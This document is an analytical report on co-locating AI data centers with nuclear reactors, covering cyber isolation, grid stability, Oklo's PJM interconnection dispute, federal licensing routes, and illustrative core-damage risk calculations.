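| Information | Purpose | Rules for the plant and grid companies | What binds the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter readings | Show how much power the data center uses, for billing and for enforcing limits | The grid operator's tariff and the plant's interconnection service agreement; CIP standards for the grid operator's control systems | Its contracts for power and transmission service |
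| Protection signals | Open a breaker when a line has a fault or the plant stops | 73.54 for plant equipment that could trip the reactor; CIP standards for important utility equipment | The utility's connection requirements and its contract with the plant |
| Operating notices | Give warning of outages, tests and large changes in demand | NERC's standard on coordination between nuclear plants and the grid; the tariff, for orders to reduce demand | Its contracts |
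| Emergency notices | Tell people to stay indoors or leave | The plant's emergency plan; 73.54 for the plant's communication systems | Its agreement with the plant, and official orders |

Meter readings are the easiest to handle, because they need to travel in only one direction and an error is more likely to affect billing than the reactor. Protection signals need the most care, because they act within a fraction of a second, before a person can check them. They are also very simple, and dedicated equipment can carry them. The plant's owner can further reduce the plant's dependence on the data center by keeping the breaker and its relays on the plant's side, under 10 CFR 73.54.

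Operating notices can go by telephone or in writing, and a person considers them before acting, but they still matter to the plant. One of EPRI's main findings about co-location is that planners must understand the data center's total demand, including regular variations and long-term trends. Much of that information must come from the data center's owner, which may regard its computing schedule as a trade secret.

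The coordination standard FERC approved in *Mandatory Reliability Standard for Nuclear Plant Interface Coordination* (2008) doesn't fill this gap. It binds only a nuclear plant's operator and the companies that supply its backup power and transmission service, so the plant's owner has to write equivalent terms into the sale.

### Reaching the reactor's controls

In *The Co-location Quandary*, an opinion article for RTO Insider, Shahid Mahdi (2026), a director at the energy-regulation data company EnerKnol, argued strongly against co-location, asking whether joining AI data centers to reactors was "engineering a catastrophic vulnerability". The article combines three worries that need different evidence: an intruder might reach the reactor's controls through the data center, a compromised data center might disturb the plant through its power demand, and the plant's operators might shut it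 down as a precaution.

The possibility that an attacker could reach a plant's controls through a data center is the most alarming and has the least evidence behind it. Mahdi called every server farm a "potential backdoor" to critical infrastructure but gave no example of an attacker who had used one to reach a power plant. There is no known case at a reactor. The power line between the sites doesn't connect their computer networks, and an attacker working from another country gains little from the buildings being close.

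The isolation that 73.54 requires is the barrier between the data center and the reactor's controls. If the owner has applied it properly, the data center's network is like any other outside network. A 2017 break-in offers some support for this. Hackers, whom US prosecutors later identified as Russian intelligence officers, got into the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. The company said that plant operations were unaffected because the operating systems were separate. A neighboring data center should be further removed from a reactor's controls than the plant's own office computers are.

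This evidence is limited because one failed or incomplete intrusion can't show that isolation always works, and few data centers have been connected to a nuclear plant long enough to provide a record. The cyber security plans are also confidential, so outsiders can't check how an owner has dealt with the new connection. The claim seems unlikely, as long as the NRC's inspectors look closely at any equipment the two sites share.

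### Disturbing the plant through its power demand

An intruder could change how much electricity the data center uses even if the plant's network stays isolated. Section 73.54 does not require the data center to prevent this.

There is good evidence that data center demand can disrupt the grid, but all of it comes from accidents and normal operation. In Virginia, data centers using thousands of megawatts disconnected within moments of a fault. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of the power systems in AI data centers, notes that sudden disconnection and return can cause large swings in frequency and voltage, and that a site's behavior depends jointly on its computing work, power equipment, energy storage and protection. That conclusion doesn't address nuclear plants or attacks, but it suggests that an intruder's influence would depend heavily on which of those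 systems the data center's owner had kept separate.

The plant's main barrier is its own protective equipment, which responds to a loss of load whatever the cause. The most likely serious result is therefore a trip, after which the plant would lose electricity output and rely more on offsite power for a time. If the owner's safety evaluation already assumes that the whole data center can disconnect at once, it covers much of this risk.

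The estimate of frequency is harder to defend. Under 50.59, the owner has to judge whether a change would increase the frequency of accidents more than minimally, and it can base that judgment on how often equipment fails. But equipment failure rates are little help in estimating how often someone might cause a disturbance on purpose. The owner could address this by showing that the plant would remain safe even if large losses of load were much more common than expected.

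Limits on how fast demand may change could also help. According to Song and colleagues, Alberta's grid operator lets a large customer change its demand by up to 10 MW a minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60 MW. A 480 MW data center would take 48 minutes to start up or shut down in Alberta and eight in Denmark. These rules were written for normal operation, and they protect against a compromise only if the equipment that enforces them is independent of the data center's other computers. They can't prevent a sudden drop in demand when a breaker opens.

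### Shutting down as a precaution

Mahdi's central question was whether a nuclear plant would have to "trip offline" if the data center beside it were hit by ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. His example was Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the company's business computers and demanded $5 million, by Mahdi's account. The group did not touch the pipeline's controls, but Colonial shut the pipeline down anyway for about five days.

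Mahdi attributed the decision to "blind panic" and to the company's inability to separate its business network from its control network. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told the US Senate the following month that it was a deliberate step to keep the attack from reaching the controls. Either way, the case shows that an attack on office computers can stop physical equipment it never reached, because the people in charge cannot be sure how far it has spread.

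This makes a precautionary shutdown the most plausible of Mahdi's worries, but Colonial owned both of its networks and relied on its business systems every day. A nuclear plant belongs to a different company from the data center and doesn't need the data center's computers to operate. The plant must also identify and protect its own control systems in advance, which should make it easier to establish that an attack hasn't affected them. At Wolf Creek, intruders got into the plant company's own business network, and the plant did not have to shut down.

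Shutting down the reactor would also be a poor way to contain a computer attack, because the fuel would still need cooling and the plant would still depend on its control and safety systems. Operators would usually do better to cut the communication links with the data center first. If they were worried about the data center's power demand, they could ask it to move to its backup generators in stages and then open the breaker. A plant with a strong grid connection could keep selling its electricity throughout.

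If operators did decide to stop the reactor, they could normally reduce its power gradually, without the abrupt shutdown Mahdi described. He was right that a stop of more than a day or so would cost millions of dollars, since a 1,200 MW unit earns about $1.4 million a day at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The region would also lose a large plant's output, which could be serious on a hot afternoon.

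Whether operators could avoid this depends partly on what the data center's owner tells them and when. The plant must report a harmful cyber attack on its protected systems to the NRC within an hour, but neither the NRC's rule nor the CIP standards require a data center to warn the plant when the data center's systems are attacked. A cloud-computing company might want to investigate for days before telling anyone outside, and during that time the plant's operators could see unusual changes in demand without knowing the cause. The contract between the companies should therefore set a deadline for warnings and specify which links each side may cut without asking the other.

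Mahdi wanted Congress, FERC and NERC to go further. He proposed that the law require technology companies to pay for "military-grade network segmentation" and to prove that a breach of their servers could not force the reactor to shut down. He was right that FERC's case on co-location in PJM focused on costs and grid reliability. It's also fair for the data center to pay for protection that wouldn't be needed without it.

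It is harder to place the burden of proof on the data center, because it can't see the plant's confidential cyber security plan and has no authority over the plant operators' decisions. "Military-grade" is also not a defined standard. The NRC could instead ask the plant's owner to show that the plant can keep running safely if it loses every data link to the data center. The agency already approves the owner's cyber security plan and inspects how the owner carries it out, so it would not need authority over the data center.

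## New reactors planned for AI campuses

At Susquehanna, Amazon's data center had to fit around a plant that had been running for about 40 years. A developer that plans a reactor and a data center together can lay out the switchyard, roads and fences for both, and include the data center's fuel tanks in the reactor's original safety analysis. The public can also see more, because a company that wants an NRC license for a new reactor has to publish most of its application, and neighbors can request a hearing. After the NRC issues the license, the owner would use the less public 50.59 test for most changes.

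New reactors also add to the electricity supply, whereas Amazon's project would have taken electricity from other customers. In April 2026, FERC accepted PJM's procedures for using new power plants to serve co-located customers, according to Troutman Energy Report.

The main difficulty is that a data center can be ready years before a new type of reactor. Developers therefore plan to use other power sources before or alongside the reactor, and some campuses described as nuclear would rely on those sources for most or all of their power. Oklo's project in Virginia would be one-fifth nuclear, and the current plan for a campus at Paducah, Kentucky, includes no reactor.

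### Oklo's application in Virginia

In April 2026, Oklo, a California company that develops small reactors, applied to connect a 750 MW power plant in Virginia to PJM's grid. According to Oklo's *Emergency Complaint, Request for Fast Track Processing* (2026), the plant would combine 150 MW of nuclear power, 300 MW of gas power and 300 MW of fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel through a chemical reaction. The nuclear power would probably come from two of Oklo's Aurora reactors, at up to 75 MW each, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo claims PJM improperly dropped its Virginia project* (2026).

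The public version of the complaint redacts the project's purpose and does not name a data center. Oklo told Nuclear News that the project was at an early stage and that the company had not committed to building it or to this mix of generators.

PJM studies new power plants in batches. Each developer supplies a computer model of how its plant would respond to a disturbance, and PJM combines the models into a simulation of the whole grid. On May 15 PJM told Oklo that its model produced errors when the simulation started. Oklo had ten business days to correct them and sent a revised model. On August 3 PJM dropped the project from the batch.

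According to Howland (2026), in *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*, PJM told Oklo that the company had never shown the plant could ride through a sudden drop in grid voltage. Oklo asked FERC to put the project back in the study cycle. It argued that PJM's guidelines require a ride-through test only for equipment connected through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Oklo had therefore tested only the plant's fuel cells, which need inverters, and not its gas and nuclear units, which have ordinary spinning generators. It thought that including those units would have hidden how the fuel cells behaved.

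PJM (2026) answered on September 4 that it had used a stability test that every project must pass, and had not applied the ride-through test to the whole plant. The stability test simulates a short circuit lasting five cycles of alternating current, or about 83 milliseconds, after which the plant must return smoothly to its earlier output. The ride-through test for inverters uses nine cycles.

PJM said Oklo's first model had been stable at full output, despite its errors. To remove the errors, Oklo deleted the parts that represented excitation limiters, which keep a generator's voltage controls within safe bounds. When PJM ran the revised model at 750 MW, the simulated gas and nuclear units became unstable, possibly because of the deletion. Oklo appeared to have tested the revised model with only the 300 MW of fuel cells running.

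PJM had the better engineering argument, because a model that works at 300 MW can't show how a 750 MW plant would affect the grid. But PJM was partly responsible for the confusion. Oklo's complaint quotes PJM as telling the company that the project failed to show stability "for all fuel types through the low voltage ride through (LVRT) test". PJM's application software also had no suitable entry for fuel cells, so Oklo's consultant had entered them as a solar plant. This supports Oklo's point that PJM had not designed its process for such a mixture.

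Oklo also complained that PJM had given it no proper chance to fix the new problems. A reviewer posted them on the application website on June 24, but Oklo said it got no email about them until PJM dropped the project almost six weeks later. Oklo said PJM also left two meeting requests unanswered during that time.

PJM replied that its tariff gives each developer one chance to correct an application. PJM had accepted 715 projects, including four others from Oklo, and said that reinstating this application could delay the whole batch by about two months. Emailing Oklo in June would have been courteous, but Oklo had already used its one chance to make corrections.

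FERC denied the complaint on September 24, finding that Oklo had not shown that PJM violated its tariff, according to Troutman Energy Report. Oklo may apply again in a later batch. In its complaint, Oklo estimated the delay at 14 months or more, but *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (Howland, 2026) gives Oklo's estimate as at least 18 months.

PJM tested an incomplete simulation, so the decision does not mean that Oklo's reactors are unstable. It does show that combining several kinds of generator is itself a design problem. A data center on the same connection would make the problem harder, because its demand could disappear and return during the same fault. A campus with no grid connection would not need to pass PJM's test, but it would need a stable design even more, because it would have no large grid to help it recover.

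In June 2026 FERC approved a faster PJM process for a limited number of new plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, which may be hard for the first reactor of a new design. In October FERC rejected a separate PJM proposal called Bring Your Own New Capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC found that parts of it appeared to be outside FERC's authority and that PJM had not shown the rest to be fair.

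### Paducah: 4.6 GW and no reactor

On July 29, 2026, the Energy Department announced a data-center campus at its site near Paducah, where the government used to enrich uranium. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment company, would build and run the data center, and the power company NextEra Energy would supply its electricity.

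*Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) refers to 4,600 megawatts (MW) of "dedicated generation", but none of it is nuclear. Brookfield lists up to 2,000 MW of gas generation and up to 2,600 MW of batteries. Batteries only store electricity, so the campus could generate at most 2,000 MW.

The data center would have a capacity of up to 1,800 MW, according to a fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), the partners' name for the project. If the data center and the gas plant both ran at their maximum, the plant would have only 200 MW to spare. The Department of Energy says that generation and storage together would exceed the campus's needs and that the surplus could go to the regional grid. The batteries could add to that surplus for a few hours but would then need recharging.

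According to the fact sheet, the data center and batteries could start as early as 2028, but the gas plant would not start before 2032. For up to four years, the data center would need power from the grid or other generators. This could greatly affect the region's electricity supply, even though the developers plan to have enough generation for the data center eventually.

These plans are tentative. The Paducah American Energy Hub calls the campus a "proposed project", and the companies still had to negotiate and sign the final contracts when they announced it. The partners could add a reactor later, but they are not known to have proposed one. Until they do, the NRC's rules on reactor safety and security do not apply to the campus.

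### The executive orders of May 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. Three of them affect new reactors for AI campuses:

- Executive Order 14299 told the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors at its own sites, partly to power AI. It aimed to have the first one running within 30 months, by November 2027. It also told the Army to start operating a reactor at a US base by the end of September 2028.
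- Executive Order 14301 set up a pilot program for test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.
- Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense department had already tested. The NRC was to concentrate on risks that those departments had not examined.

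Order 14299 also directed the Energy Department to start designating AI data centers that are at its sites or work with them as critical defense facilities, where appropriate. The equipment that powers them could then count as defense infrastructure, which matters mainly in a grid emergency. The designation does not by itself set rules for a data center's guards or computer security.

In July 2025 the department chose Paducah, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for AI data centers. The plan to power Paducah's campus with gas shows that a campus on federal land need not include a reactor, whatever the order's aims.

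The department's authority over commercial reactors is open to dispute. Federal law lets the department build and run reactors for its own purposes without an NRC license, but a commercial power reactor normally needs one. A privately owned reactor that sells electricity to a private data center looks commercial, even if it stands on federal land. The department could argue that the data center serves national security, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

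### From a department's approval to an NRC license

Oklo is using both routes. It broke ground on its first Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory in September 2025 under the pilot program. In June 2026 the Energy Department approved the preliminary safety analysis, which Nuclear News describes as the third of five steps toward authorization. In August another Oklo reactor, Groves, reached criticality in Texas with the department's authorization. A reactor can reach criticality at very low power and without a turbine, so doing so does not mean that it can supply a data center.

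In 2022 the NRC denied Oklo a license for an earlier, 1.5 MW version of its Aurora reactor because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment. Oklo was allowed to apply again, and it is now discussing a different design with the NRC, which is auditing Oklo's work with the Energy Department.

In January 2026, the NRC released guidance that lets its staff observe the Energy and Defense departments' reactor reviews, ask questions and offer comments. NRC (2026) said that staff would treat this like the discussions they already have with companies before an application. According to *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026), critics of Trump's order had worried that the NRC would not be able to double-check the departments' conclusions. Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel, told Camacho that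 the agency's own licensing process was "not being displaced".

Draft guidance later in the year supports her reading. It covers ten subjects, including security, emergency preparedness, fire protection and hazards near the site. *The NRC Seeks Public Comment By May 18 On Interim Guidance* (Jacobs, 2026) explains that a developer would still have to submit a complete application and meet every NRC requirement, but could reuse analyses from a department's review. NRC staff could then adjust how deeply they examined those subjects. The draft does not cover applications under Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, although a related proposed rule would also change Part 53. No final version is known.

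How much a developer can reuse from earlier tests should depend on the subject. A test in Idaho may be good evidence of how the fuel behaves, and the NRC would gain little by repeating it. But the test would not show how the reactor responds when a 300 MW data center disconnects, or whether smoke from the data center's diesel tanks could reach the control room. Under Trump's order, the NRC is supposed to examine risks like these, which come from the new site and customer, so a faster review should still cover them fully.

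### Security and cyber rules on each route

The choice of route also determines who sets the security rules.

| Route | Physical and cyber security | Public role |
|---|---|---|
| NRC license under the older rules | 10 CFR 73.55 and 73.56 for guards and vetting; 73.54 for computers | Can request a hearing |
| NRC license under Part 53 | NRC physical security rules; 73.110 for computers | Can request a hearing |
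| Energy Department authorization | The department's own security and cyber directives, applied through its agreement with the developer | No NRC hearing |
| Defense Department authorization | Military rules for the reactor, its computers and the base | No NRC hearing |
| A department's authorization, then an NRC license | The department's rules at first; NRC rules for the licensed plant | Can request a hearing on the license |

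A developer that expects to need an NRC license later should build to NRC security standards from the start, because moving walls and rewiring controls is expensive. According to Jacobs, the draft guidance gives similar advice about safety documents, encouraging developers to plan for NRC licensing before or during a department's review.

None of these routes automatically applies nuclear security rules to the data center. But on federal land the Energy Department is the landlord, so it could require guards, background checks or warnings of cyber attacks as terms of the lease. A lease with these terms could close some of the gaps at a plant like Susquehanna.

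The federal route gives the Energy Department a conflict of interest, because it has to judge the safety of projects it is also trying to promote. The Atomic Energy Commission once had both jobs. Congress split it up in 1974 and created the NRC, largely because of this conflict. The department has decades of experience with its own reactors, but those reactors had no paying customer waiting for power by a certain date.

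### Why a reactor with no grid connection is difficult

A developer could avoid PJM's queue and FERC's rules by connecting a reactor directly to the campus. EPRI seriously considers this option in its guide, which is mainly about new plants, but judges it unsuitable in most cases. A reactor relies on the grid for several functions, and the campus would have to provide all of them.

Offsite power is the most important for safety. Without it, a conventional reactor's emergency generators would become the main supply for cooling after a shutdown, and the plant would need another backup behind them. In some small reactors, the coolant circulates naturally, without pumps. The NRC accepted that one such design, from the US company NuScale, does not depend on offsite power for safety, though the plant would still need power for its ordinary equipment.

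Restarting a reactor takes more power than keeping it safe while it is shut down. The main coolant pumps of a large reactor can need 20 MW or more, and emergency generators are usually too small to run them. The campus would need larger generators or another reactor that was still operating. In conventional reactors, a by-product of fission called xenon-135 builds up for several hours after a shutdown and absorbs neutrons. Late in a fuel cycle, it can prevent a restart for a day or more. Xenon has little effect in fast reactors such as Aurora, so they avoid this delay.

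French nuclear reactors regularly adjust their output to match demand, which is called load following. But they change their output by only a few percent a minute, which is too slow for the swings in power demand during AI training. Batteries would have to cover the difference, or the plant would have to waste steam.

The developer also has to size the plant for more than the computers. EPRI says that a data center typically uses 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, mainly because of cooling. A 300 MW plant could therefore support about 215 to 250 MW of computers, before allowing for repairs and refueling.

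### Several small reactors sharing a load

Developers of small reactors say that using several units can solve the outage problem, because the others keep running while one refuels. This is right in principle, but how well it works depends heavily on the number of spare units.

A 300 MW data center with no grid connection would need four 75 MW reactors running at all times. If each reactor is available 93% of the time, close to the record of today's US plants, and their outages are unrelated, a site with exactly four reactors would have all of them running 0.93⁴ of the time, or 75%. The table shows the results with spare units added.

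| Reactors built | Total capacity | Time with at least four running | Hours a year with too little power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 MW | 74.8% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 375 MW | 95.8% | 370 |
| 6 | 450 MW | 99.4% | 51 |
| 7 | 525 MW | 99.93% | 6 |
| 8 | 600 MW | 99.99% | Less than 1 |

Large data centers often aim for less than an hour of interruption a year. To meet that target with reactors alone, the owner would have to build twice the capacity it needed. A shortage would not shut down the whole data center, since three reactors would still supply 225 MW. The owner could also improve the result for five or six units by not refueling two at once. But the first reactors of a new design may well be available less than 93% of the time, and a design flaw could stop all of them at once.

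Gas generators or a grid connection would usually provide spare capacity more cheaply than extra reactors. Oklo's Virginia mix therefore makes sense, since losing one 75 MW reactor would remove only a tenth of the plant's output. But most of the plant's electricity would come from gas and fuel cells, and the fuel cells may run on gas too. A company that chose nuclear power to cut its carbon emissions would cut them much less with this mix than with reactors alone.

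Sharing the load among several reactors also does little if the data center disconnects. Without a grid connection, every running reactor would lose its load at the same moment, however many there were. Each would have to withstand a complete loss of load, or a fault lasting a fraction of a second could cut off the campus's whole power supply.

Oklo says its Aurora reactor can run for ten years or more on one load of fuel. That would eliminate most refueling outages, but not maintenance or unexpected repairs. No commercial Aurora has yet operated to test the claim.

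### What regulators have approved

Companies often announce small reactors long before anyone has permission to run them. The main examples had reached different stages by early December 2026.

| Project | Approved | Still missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale 77 MW reactor module | NRC approved the design in May 2025 | A license to build and operate a plant at a particular site |
| Hermes 2, a Kairos Power plant in Tennessee meant to supply the grid and support Google's data centers | NRC issued construction permits in November 2024 | A license to operate |
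| Oklo's Aurora in Idaho | Energy Department approved the preliminary safety analysis | The department's final authorization; an NRC license for commercial use |
| Oklo's Groves in Texas | Energy Department authorized the reactor, which reached criticality | An NRC license for commercial use |
| Oklo's 750 MW plant in Virginia | Nothing known | A place in a PJM study; a reactor license; a decision to build |
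| Paducah campus | Energy Department selected the developers | Final contracts; no reactor proposed |

The NRC is not known to have licensed any reactor to supply only a data center. A design approval is still useful, because later applicants don't have to reargue matters the NRC has settled. The approval does not cover the neighboring data center or its power demand.

### Smaller emergency zones

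Developers also say that small reactors can be much closer to their customers because their emergency planning zones can be far smaller than the 10 miles usual for large plants. In 2023 the NRC adopted a rule that lets the owner of a small or advanced reactor calculate the zone from the possible release. The zone must include any place where a person could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release begins. If the calculated dose outside the plant's land is below that, the zone can end at the site boundary.

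The idea has a sound basis, because a small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one, and some designs would release it more slowly. The NRC approved NuScale's method for calculating such a zone in 2022. But the rule requires each applicant to justify the size of its own zone, and an applicant planning eight reactors on one campus has to consider an event that damages several at once, such as an earthquake.

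A smaller zone would make a data center next door easier to run. Local authorities would not need special plans to evacuate its staff, and an accident would be less likely to cut it off from repair crews and diesel deliveries. But the staff could be just outside the boundary, with no evacuation plan made in advance, so they would depend more on the calculation being right. If the NRC adopts the security changes it proposed in June 2026, a similar calculation could also be used to justify fewer guards at the reactor. An error about how much radiation could escape might then weaken both the plant's security and its emergency planning, so the NRC should check that estimate especially carefully when hundreds of people will work next door.

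## Could failures at one facility spread to the other?

A reactor accident could endanger people working at the data center next to it. A failure at the data center could also affect the reactor, and one storm could disable both. *Navigating Integration* (Talbot, Bryan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, says co-location might improve safety but lists "how safety is impacted" among the open questions. No known study has yet calculated the added risk for an actual reactor and data center.

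### New failures and more frequent ones

Most of the proposed dangers could arise at a nuclear plant or a data center alone, so they aren't new failure modes. For example, a reactor can lose much of its load when a fault cuts it off from the grid, and its designers planned for that. A data center that often disconnected would make such losses more frequent, but the plant would respond with the same equipment.

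The 50.59 evaluation covers known and new types of failure separately. Engineers already have a model of what happens after a known failure and only need to revise how often it starts, but they have no model for a new one, and the plant's safety systems may not suit it.

*A Conceptual Risk Assessment Framework for Nuclear Power Plants* (Marchetti and Groth, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the risk that a data center would add to a nuclear plant. Analysts would list the ways the data center or its connection could fail, by accident or through a cyber attack, and match each one to an event that nuclear risk studies already include, such as load rejection. They would then build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, that ends in core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel, usually from overheating). Comparing the results with and without the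 data center would give the added risk. The paper supplies no probabilities, so it does not calculate that risk itself.

Their matching step implies that they mostly expect known failures with new causes. But they warn that existing risk studies usually stop at the plant's boundary and can miss sequences that involve both sites. The most likely new failures are sequences in which each facility makes the other's problem worse. For example, a data center could start drawing grid power when the reactor trips, lowering the voltage for the plant's pumps. Loss of offsite power is a known event, but it can only happen this way when both facilities are involved.

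### Radiation, blackouts and lost computing

A release of radiation would be the most serious result, and it requires the most failures. After a reactor shuts down, its cooling has to fail for long enough to damage the fuel, and then radioactive material has to escape from the containment building. Core damage is therefore more likely than a large release. At Three Mile Island, the fuel was damaged, but most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building.

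A regional power failure could happen without any damage to a reactor. It would start with the sudden loss of more generation or demand than the grid could absorb, and one co-located site is unlikely to cause that. If a 480 MW data center disconnects from a 1,200 MW reactor and the reactor then trips, the grid loses 720 MW, which is less than the loss of a whole large reactor that operators already prepare for. A greater danger is that many sites disconnect from the grid in response to one fault, as data centers did in Virginia in July 2024. Co-location would make this worse if the same fault also tripped several reactors.

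Losing a large block of AI computing is much more likely and usually less harmful. A US reactor trips unexpectedly about once every two years of operation (Johnson and Ma, 2023, *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*). Each time, a data center without a grid supply would have to switch to its own generators or shut down. A company training an AI model can usually resume from the last saved copy, so it may lose only a few hours' work. The harm would be greater if hospitals or public services relied on models running at the site and the company had no spare computers elsewhere.

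### Chains of failure already proposed

The table lists chains of failure that engineers, companies or critics have publicly described. One comes from *Generic Risk Assessment and Siting Guidance* (Vedros and Cadogan, 2025), an INL presentation about refineries, paper mills and other industrial customers near reactors.

| Chain | Proposed by | Evidence | Existing barrier | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
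| The data center disconnects, and the loss of load trips the reactor | EPRI; Marchetti and Groth | Many data centers have disconnected at once; no known case tripped a reactor | The grid takes the surplus; the plant's controls lower its power | How often a data center behind the meter would disconnect |
| A fault on the data center's line interrupts offsite power | EPRI | Studies of hydrogen plants; no known case at a data center | Relays, a second offsite circuit, emergency generators | Whether one mistake could disable several relays |
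| The reactor stops, and the data center draws power from the grid | PPL | Happened at Susquehanna in November 2023, with no known harm to the plant | Equipment that disconnects the data center | How often that equipment fails |
| A fire or explosion damages the switchyard or sends smoke into the control room | EPRI; Eachus | Blast calculations for hydrogen; a resident's account of the fuel at Susquehanna | Distance, separate tanks, control-room ventilation | The combined effect of all the fuel at a large campus |
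| A spill fouls a water intake that both sites use | Vedros and Cadogan | A recognized industrial hazard; no known case at a data center | Distance and engineered barriers | Which sites would share an intake |
| A failure in a shared cooling system disturbs the reactor | Marchetti and Groth | A concept only | The reactor's own safety cooling | Whether anyone will build such a system |
| An intruder changes the data center's demand, or operators stop the reactor as a precaution | Marchetti and Groth; Mahdi | No known case at a reactor | Isolated networks; the plant's protection system | How often to expect a deliberate disturbance |
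| A reactor accident forces the data center's staff to leave | EPRI | Officials have advised people to leave after one US reactor accident | Containment; computers at other sites | How long the data center could run with few staff |

Only one entry, the unplanned use of grid power, is known to have happened between a US reactor and its neighboring data center. The others are based on calculations, events elsewhere, or reasoning about what could happen. Few data centers have run beside reactors for long, so the lack of other known incidents is weak evidence either way.

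### How nuclear engineers add up the risk

Core damage frequency is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. Engineers calculate it from initiating events, which are unplanned events that force a running reactor to shut down. They multiply the frequency of each event (*f*) by the probability that enough safety systems then fail to damage the core (*p*), and add the results:

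core damage frequency = (*f*₁ × *p*₁) + (*f*₂ × *p*₂) + (*f*₃ × *p*₃) + ...

A data center could increase the total by making an event more frequent, which raises *f*, or by weakening something the plant needs after the event, such as offsite power, which raises *p*.

The NRC's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) gives average values of *p* for US reactors. Analysts found each value by calculating a plant's core damage frequency with the event happening once a year, then subtracting the frequency with the event never happening. The values differ between the two types of US reactor. A boiling-water reactor, like those at Susquehanna, makes steam in the reactor itself. A pressurized-water reactor, the more common type, keeps its reactor water from boiling and makes steam in a separate circuit.

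Multiplying the NRC's values by the event frequencies in the same report gives about 12 core-damage accidents per million years of operation for an average pressurized-water reactor. Loss of offsite power accounts for a third of that total. The total is incomplete because the index covers about 60% of the risk from causes inside the plant and leaves out external hazards such as earthquakes.

### An illustration: how many extra trips would matter?

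This example shows how many extra events would add one core-damage accident per million years of reactor operation. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any plant. Under NRC guidance on license changes, an increase below that rate is very small, though a larger increase can still be acceptable.

The probabilities come from the NRC's 2007 index, and the frequencies of trips and condenser losses from Johnson and Ma's 2023 report. The frequency of lost offsite power, 0.0236 a year, is from Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events*, and covers 2009 to 2023. For ordinary trips at a pressurized-water reactor, the calculation is:

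0.000001 ÷ 0.000000797 = 1.25 extra trips a year

| Reactor and event | Events per year now | Chance of core damage after one event | Extra events per year that would add one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water: ordinary trip | 0.43 | 1 in 1.25 million | 1.25 |
| Pressurized-water: loss of the condenser | 0.025 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.043, or one in 23 years |
| Pressurized-water: loss of offsite power | 0.024 | 1 in 8,900 | 0.009, or one in 112 years |
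| Boiling-water: ordinary trip | 0.56 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1.8 |
| Boiling-water: loss of the condenser | 0.042 | 1 in 232,000 | 0.23, or one in 4 years |
| Boiling-water: loss of offsite power | 0.024 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.016, or one in 61 years |

In an ordinary trip, the plant's main ways of removing heat keep working. The condenser turns used steam back into water and normally carries away the reactor's heat, so losing it makes a shutdown harder.

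A pressurized-water reactor would have to trip about four times as often as it does now for ordinary trips to add one in a million to its annual risk. Large groups of data centers in Virginia disconnected three times in about two years. If every disconnection like these tripped the reactor, the 1.5 extra trips a year would add about 1.2 in a million. A plant with a strong grid connection would probably stay online through most of them.

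A loss of offsite power adds far more risk than a reactor trip. One extra loss in 112 years would add as much risk as 1.25 extra trips every year. A plant could run for its whole life without that extra loss, so a good operating record at one site could not show that the data center's connection was safe enough.

A data center could also add risk without causing a single extra trip. Johnson and Ma's 2024 report puts the chance that a trip leads to a loss of offsite power at 0.19%. Suppose a poor connection raised it to 2.3%, because the data center sometimes kept drawing power after the reactor stopped. With 0.43 trips a year, the added risk would be:

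0.43 × (0.023 − 0.0019) × 0.000112 ≈ 0.000001

That is again about one in a million a year. A safety study that counted only extra trips would miss it.

The 2007 probabilities come from old models. US plants have since added portable pumps and generators in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, which should make core damage after a loss of offsite power less likely. Plants also differ from the average, so an owner would need to repeat the calculation with its own model. The calculation should also cover the construction period, because work in a switchyard can accidentally interrupt offsite power. EPRI has developed adjustment factors that let risk analysts account for such work while the plant is running.

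### Separation, containment and backup power

A failure at one facility would probably not have serious consequences at the other. For a fire at the data center to make the reactor fuel overheat, it would have to affect equipment some distance away, and the plant's backup systems would have to fail. Even then, the containment would still stand between the fuel and the public. If the data center lost power from the reactor, it would have its own generators, and its owner may have computers elsewhere.

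Vedros and Cadogan support the argument about distance. They found that changes inside a plant to serve an industrial customer make initiating events only minimally more frequent. The largest increase was 7.7%, for a break in a main steam line, and a data center that takes only electricity would not need the new steam pipes. To protect the plant from explosions, heat and toxic gas from the customer's site, they recommend a safe distance, engineered barriers or both.

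The record of backup power is also good. Johnson and Ma counted 91 losses of offsite power at operating US reactors between 1988 and 2022, none of which led to core damage. But that is too few to test the models closely. Even if the probability of core damage per loss were ten times the 2007 value for pressurized-water reactors, there would still be about a 90% chance of no accident in 91 losses. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) evaluates the reliability of emergency power systems more directly, at 93 US reactors.

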